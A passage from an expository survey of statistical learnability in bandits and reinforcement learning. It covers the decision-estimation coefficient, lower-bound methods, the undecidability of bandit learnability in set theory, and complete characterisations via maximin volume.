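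| the same with total variance $\Lambda$ announced round by round, $A\le d\le\sqrt{AT}$ | $d$ | regret $\sqrt{A\Lambda}+d$ | needed for some class of each dimension |
| ReLU with 20 inputs and best reward 0.1 | at least 72 million | at least 36 million plays for an even chance of any reward | needed |
| cubic ridge bandit | $d^3$ | regret $d^3+d\sqrt T$ | standard bound too large by a factor of $d$ |
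| logistic model with small costs | grows exponentially with $S$; localised, order $d$ | regret at most $d\sqrt{S\,c^\star T}$ for very large $T$ | global dimension too large, localised one suffices |

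## Could one quantity characterise learnability in bandits and reinforcement learning?

In binary classification, the VC dimension of a class determines whether it can be learned from random examples and, up to constants, how many examples it takes. A finite check can show that the dimension is at least $d$, because it is enough to find one set of $d$ points that the class shatters.

For exploration, the only test the eluder dimension offers is whether it is finite. Spanning capacity comes closer to characterising learnability, but only for policy classes and when the learner has a generative model.

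### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, proposed a quantity that covers bandits and decision processes together. The learner knows a class $\mathcal M$ of models that contains the true one. In each round it makes a decision $\pi$, which is an action in a bandit and a whole policy in a decision process. Model $M$ then gives a distribution $M(\pi)$ over what the learner observes, whether a single reward or a complete episode. Let $f^M(\pi)$ be the mean reward and $\pi_M$ the best decision under $M$. For a reference model $\bar M$ and a number $\gamma>0$, the decision-estimation coefficient is

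$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\bar M)=\inf_{p}\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\Big[f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)-\gamma\,D_H^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p$ is a distribution over decisions, and $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. The reference $\bar M$ stands for the learner's current guess. A bad decision counts for less if its outcome would show that the guess is wrong, and $\gamma$ sets how much less. If the coefficient is $c$, some $p$ keeps the expected regret in every model to at most $c$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected squared distance. SquareCB's single-round inequality has the same form.

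The matching algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions, repeats three steps:

1. Estimate a model $\hat M_t$ from the data so far.
2. Find the distribution $p_t$ that attains the minimum for $\bar M=\hat M_t$.
3. Draw a decision from $p_t$ and add the outcome to the data.

Adding up the rounds gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\;\le\;T\cdot\max_t\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\hat M_t)+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\big[D_H^2(M^\star(\pi_t),\hat M_t(\pi_t))\big],$$

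where $M^\star$ is the true model. The last sum is ordinary prediction error. For a finite class, a standard method of combining predictions keeps it below $\log|\mathcal M|$ on average, so the regret is at most about $\min_\gamma\{T\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma+\gamma\log|\mathcal M|\}$.

For the lower bound, we run any learner on the reference model and let $p$ be its average play. By definition, there is a model $M$ for which the bracketed expression averages at least $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ under $p$. The learner can behave differently in $M$ only to the extent that it can tell $M$ from $\bar M$, and Foster and colleagues show that this reduces its loss by at most about $\gamma$ times the distance. The loss per round in $M$ is therefore at least about $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$, unless the total regret already exceeds $\gamma$. This gives a lower bound of roughly $\max_\gamma\min\{T\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma,\gamma\}$,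 with the coefficient restricted to models close to the reference.

### The coefficient of a bandit with $A$ arms

Let every arm in the reference model pay 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise. In model $M_i$, arm $i$ pays 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta$ and the other arms are unchanged. A learner that plays arm $i$ with probability $p_i$ has regret $\Delta(1-p_i)$ in $M_i$. The squared Hellinger distance between $M_i$ and the reference is at most $3\Delta^2$ on arm $i$ and zero on the others. The numbers $p_i$ average $1/A$, so the average over the $A$ models is at least

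$$\Delta\Big(1-\frac1A\Big)-\frac{3\gamma\Delta^2}{A}\;\ge\;\frac\Delta2-\frac{3\gamma\Delta^2}{A}.$$

Choosing $\Delta=A/(12\gamma)$ makes the right side $A/(48\gamma)$. The worst model is at least as bad as the average one, so the coefficient is at least $A/(48\gamma)$. SquareCB's way of choosing actions shows that it is also at most of order $A/\gamma$. The resulting lower bound on regret is of order $\sqrt{AT}$, the best possible rate.

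The table gives orders of magnitude for several problems, without logarithms unless shown.

| problem | coefficient | lower bound it gives | best possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ arms | $A/\gamma$ | $\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{AT}$ |
| $A$ arms, every pull reveals all rewards | $1/\gamma$ | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt{T\log A}$ |
| linear rewards, $d$ features | $d/\gamma$ | $\sqrt{dT}$ | $d\sqrt T$ |
| Lipschitz rewards in $d$ dimensions | $\gamma^{-1/(d+1)}$ | $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ | $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ |
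| ReLU rewards, $d$ inputs | at least $\min\{e^{d/8}/\gamma,1\}$ | exponential in $d$, up to $T$ | exponential in $d$, up to $T$ |

In a decision process with finitely many states, the coefficient is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and $H$, divided by $\gamma$. This relies on the learner seeing the whole episode. A learner that saw only the total reward would need a number of episodes exponential in $H$.

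### An optimisation problem rather than a count

Computing the coefficient requires solving a game over all distributions of decisions and all models, separately for each $\gamma$. Its value depends on the noise as well as the mean rewards. Foster and colleagues describe a bandit in which the good arm's rewards encode that arm's number in digits far after the decimal point. This hardly changes the mean rewards, but one pull of the good arm now identifies it, and the best possible regret for large $T$ falls from order $\sqrt{AT}$ to order $A$. No dimension computed from the mean reward functions alone can reflect this difference.

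Such dimensions can still bound the coefficient from above. If $e$ is the eluder dimension of the mean reward functions at scale $1/\gamma$, with a fixed reference function, and $s$ is their star number at that scale, then

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{\min\{e,\,s^2\}\,\log^2\gamma}{\gamma}\right).$$

For threshold rewards on $n$ actions, $s^2$ is 4 and $e$ is $n$, so the star number gives a much better bound. The eluder dimension gives the better bound when there is a single good arm among $n$. Neither gives a useful bound for concave rewards in $d$ dimensions, because both are exponential in $d$ while the coefficient is at most of order $d^4/\gamma$, up to logarithms.

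Foster and colleagues also prove a learnability theorem. If the complexity of estimating the model grows more slowly than $T^q$ for some $q<1$, then, under mild conditions, regret of order $T^p$ with $p<1$ is possible exactly when the coefficient falls at least as fast as some power of $1/\gamma$. The estimation condition is restrictive. A learner with only a value class can take $\mathcal M$ to be all decision processes consistent with it, and the lower bound then reproduces the known exponential hardness of linear $Q^\star$. But this $\mathcal M$ is so large that the upper bound is usually weak.

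### The cost of estimating the model

Only the upper bound contains $\log|\mathcal M|$. A refined upper bound replaces it with the logarithm of the number of decisions that could be best, but requires evaluating the coefficient on mixtures of models. For $A$ arms, this logarithm makes the refined bound too large by a factor of $\sqrt{\log A}$. For linear rewards, the upper bound is right and the lower bound is too small. With 100 features, the lower bound is $10\sqrt T$, while the true rate is $100\sqrt T$.

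*Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* (Hanneke and Yang, 2023) gives an example where both of the original bounds fail. There are infinitely many arms, of which one always gives a reward of 1 and the rest always give 0. No learner can find the good arm within a bounded number of pulls, so the worst-case regret is proportional to $T$. The upper bound is infinite. The lower bound is less than 1 because the reference has to be a model in the class, so it has its own good arm, and a single pull of that arm shows whether the reference is right.

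*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) closes some of these gaps. Its lower bound also allows mixtures of models as references. In the example, a mixture of very many models looks like a bandit in which no arm gives a reward, so the coefficient is close to 1 at any fixed $\gamma$ and the lower bound becomes linear in $T$. The lower bound still does not account for the difficulty of estimation.

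In *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024) trace this omission to how the coefficient's lower bound is proved. Statisticians have three standard methods for proving lower bounds. Le Cam's method compares two models that are hard to tell apart from the data. Fano's uses many models, no two of which share a good decision, and Assouad's places models at the corners of a cube and counts the coordinates the learner gets wrong. The coefficient's lower bound essentially uses a version of Le Cam's method, so it doesn't capture the difficulty of picking one model out of many.

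Fano's method captures that difficulty. Given $m$ equally likely models and data that carry $I$ bits of information about which is true, the learner fails with probability at least

$$1-\frac{I+1}{\log_2 m}.$$

With 1,024 models and 3 bits, this is 60%. The method is hard to apply to exploration because the information depends on what the learner tries and because one mediocre decision may be acceptable in many models.

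Chen and colleagues get around both problems with "ghost data", drawn from a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the true model. A learner that sees only ghost data can make a good decision only by luck. If the real data are close enough to the ghost data in distribution, the learner's chance of making a good decision with real data can't be much higher. Different choices of the reference distribution and the distance between distributions recover all three classical methods and the coefficient's lower bounds.

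They combine this with the fractional covering number, which measures how hard it is to estimate a good decision. Suppose the learner must draw a decision from a distribution fixed before it sees any data. It chooses the distribution that gives the highest guaranteed probability, across all models in the class, of drawing a near-optimal decision. The fractional covering number is the inverse of that probability. When the model class is convex, meaning it contains all mixtures of its members, this number and the coefficient together determine the optimal rates up to polynomial factors.

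### The dissimilarity dimension

*A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) again uses combinatorial counts. In its framework, the learner looks for an unknown target by observing how similar its queries are to the target. The framework covers both bandits and learning from statistical queries.

For a bandit, let $a_i$ be the best action for reward function $f_i$. The dissimilarity dimension at level $\alpha$ and scale $\varepsilon$ is the largest $d$ for which there are functions $f_1,\dots,f_d$ with best rewards of at least $\alpha$, and a number $c\le\alpha-\varepsilon$, such that

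$$|f_j(a_i)-c|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\qquad\text{for all }i<j.$$

A learner that tries $a_i$ gets nearly the same suboptimal reward under every later function, so it learns little about which of them is true. The paper proves regret bounds that are polynomial in this dimension.

With one good arm among $n$, the dimension is $n$. For linear rewards $\langle\theta,a\rangle$ with unit vectors in $d$ dimensions and $\alpha=1$, the dimension is between $d$ and $2d+2$ at every scale, because the table of rewards $f_j(a_i)$ has rank at most $d$. The eluder dimension of linear functions has an extra factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. But the new dimension ignores actions that are never best, so these actions cannot lower it even when they reveal information about the best action.

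### Why a finite check cannot work

Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* that no dimension with "finite character" can characterise learnability in noiseless bandits. A dimension has finite character if a finite set of points, together with the values that the class takes on them, is enough to show that the dimension is at least $d$. VC, Littlestone and eluder dimension all have this property.

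Suppose such a dimension is at least $d$ for some class, as shown by a set $X$ of $d$ actions. We pick an action $x_0$ outside $X$ and change every reward function at $x_0$ so that its value there encodes its best action. The rewards on $X$ are unchanged, so the dimension is still at least $d$. But a learner can now pull $x_0$, decode the action from the reward and pull it. One of these two actions is optimal, so two pulls are enough however large $d$ is.

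Finite checks still fail with added noise. If every function assigns $x_0$ a reward of 1, the learner can play $x_0$ forever without exploring, but the dimension is again at least $d$.

The argument works because a bandit learner chooses its own points and can avoid the hard ones. In classification, the examples may all come from $X$, so the learner doesn't benefit from the class being simple elsewhere. The same is true when an opponent picks the contexts. Raman and colleagues could therefore characterise online learning from right-or-wrong feedback with the bandit Littlestone dimension, which has a finite check when there are finitely many labels.

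### A question that set theory does not answer

Hanneke and Yang's main result also limits conditions more complicated than a finite check. They construct a class of noiseless reward functions on the real numbers whose learnability can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC). Any exact condition for learnability must therefore be undecidable in ZFC for this class too.

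Their construction starts from an advertising problem in *Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2019). A website owner sees a random sample of visitors and wants to choose the advertisement whose target group visits most often. In the undecidable case, the visitors are real numbers and the target groups are all the finite sets of real numbers.

If the visitors were whole numbers, the owner could remember only the larger of two sampled visitors, $n$, because the set $\{1,\dots,n\}$ contains both. If a rule can use part of a sample to build a finite set containing the whole sample, that set also contains most future visitors. For real numbers, such a rule exists if the continuum hypothesis is true, meaning that no infinite set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the reals. We can then order the reals so that each has only countably many before it,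 and number those predecessors. Of three reals, the owner remembers the one that comes last in this order, $x$, and whichever of the other two has the larger number, $n$, among the predecessors of $x$. The set containing $x$ and its first $n$ predecessors includes all three.

Each additional size of infinity between the whole numbers and the reals requires one more remembered point. If there are infinitely many such sizes, no rule works. ZFC does not determine how many there are.

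Hanneke and Yang turn this advertising problem into a bandit problem with two groups of arms. Pulling a random arm from the first group gives the learner a random visitor in coded form. The second group has an arm for each advertisement, whose reward reflects how often the advertisement's target audience visits, so finding a good arm amounts to finding a good advertisement. Most of the proof deals with learners that pull arms from the second group to learn exact visiting frequencies.

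Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, doubts that the advertising problem is really undecidable. He shows that no rule of the required kind on the unit interval is Borel measurable, so the continuum hypothesis provides only a rule that nobody could compute. The bandit result is open to a similar doubt, because Hanneke and Yang count any sequence of mappings as an algorithm, computable or not.

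### Restrictions that restore a characterisation

If every reward is 0 or 1, an exact condition becomes possible. Until the learner first sees a 1, every observation is 0, so it may as well fix its whole sequence of pulls in advance. Let $v$ be the best chance it can guarantee, for every function in the class that isn't zero everywhere, that a single blind draw gives reward 1. Hanneke and Yang prove that the class is learnable exactly when $v>0$, and that the number of pulls for accuracy $\varepsilon$ is between

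$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{v}-1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left\lceil\frac1v\ln\frac1\varepsilon\right\rceil-1.$$

For $v=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is between 94 and 299 pulls. The arms may have to be drawn at random. For the class of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that are 0 at finitely many points and 1 elsewhere, no fixed finite list of arms works for every function, but a uniformly random arm gives reward 1 with probability 1.

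Noise has a similar effect, because it prevents the learner from reading a code from an exact reward. In one example, one of infinitely many arms has reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and an additional arm has a reward between 0 and ½ that encodes the number of the good arm. Two pulls are enough without noise, but no bounded number is enough with Gaussian noise of any fixed size, because some of the infinitely many codes between 0 and ½ must be arbitrarily close together.

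*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*, published in 2025, covers rewards between 0 and 1 with arbitrary noise. Let

$$v_\alpha(\mathcal F)=\sup_p\ \inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \Pr_{a\sim p}\big[f(a)\ge\sup f-\alpha\big].$$

This "generalized maximin volume" is the inverse of the fractional covering number. The class $\mathcal F$ is learnable exactly when $v_\alpha(\mathcal F)>0$ for every $\alpha>0$.

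If the volume $v_\alpha$ is positive, the learner draws somewhat more than $1/v_\alpha$ arms, one of which is probably near-optimal, and pulls each repeatedly to compare them. Conversely, suppose some learner finds a near-optimal arm within $T$ pulls with probability at least ½, whatever the reward function. We run it on fair coin tosses instead of rewards. If the true rewards are also 0 or 1, the tosses match them with probability $2^{-T}$, and the learner then behaves as it would with real feedback. Its choice is therefore near-optimal with probability at least $2^{-T-1}$. The tosses don't depend on the reward function, so the same distribution over arms achieves this for every function, and $v_\alpha\ge2^{-T-1}$.

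The number of pulls is thus at least about $\log_2(1/v_\alpha)$ and at most about $1/v_\alpha$, up to logarithms and factors of $1/\alpha$. This gap is exponential, and the volume alone cannot narrow it. For example, finding one good arm among $n$ takes order $n$ pulls, but only roughly $\log n$ if there are also actions that reveal information about which arm is good, and the volume is $1/n$ in both cases. Brukhim and colleagues also show that when the noise is weak enough, the number of pulls can be far smaller than the volume suggests.

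Learnability requires a stricter condition when an opponent may change the reward function in every round. In *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits*, Hanneke and Wang (2026) measure regret against the best fixed arm in hindsight. They prove that sublinear regret is possible exactly when the volume is positive at every scale for the convex hull of the class, which contains all weighted averages of its functions. The condition is the same whether the opponent fixes the reward functions in advance or reacts to the learner.

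A simple class shows why averages matter. It contains all functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that equal 1 on half of it and 0 on the other half. If the function stays fixed, the class is easy because a random arm is optimal with probability ½. But two such functions can both equal 1 at one secret arm and be opposite everywhere else. If an opponent alternates between them, the secret arm gives a reward of 1 in every round while every other arm averages ½, and no distribution over arms gives every possible secret arm a positive probability.

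### Pulls and computing time

All these results are about the number of pulls and leave out computation. In classification, choosing the function with the fewest errors is a universal method, so the number of examples needed can be studied separately from the method. Foster and Rakhlin argue that this separation isn't possible in interactive problems, because the learner's method determines which data the learner gets.

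Brukhim and colleagues construct a class in which two pulls are always enough to identify the best action, but no algorithm can find it in polynomial time unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. This holds even though fitting a function to past data is easy for the class. The same effect occurs when one action's reward, always below ½, encodes a logical formula, and every other action is a truth assignment with reward 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Pulling the first action once reveals the entire reward function, but finding its maximum means solving the satisfiability problem.
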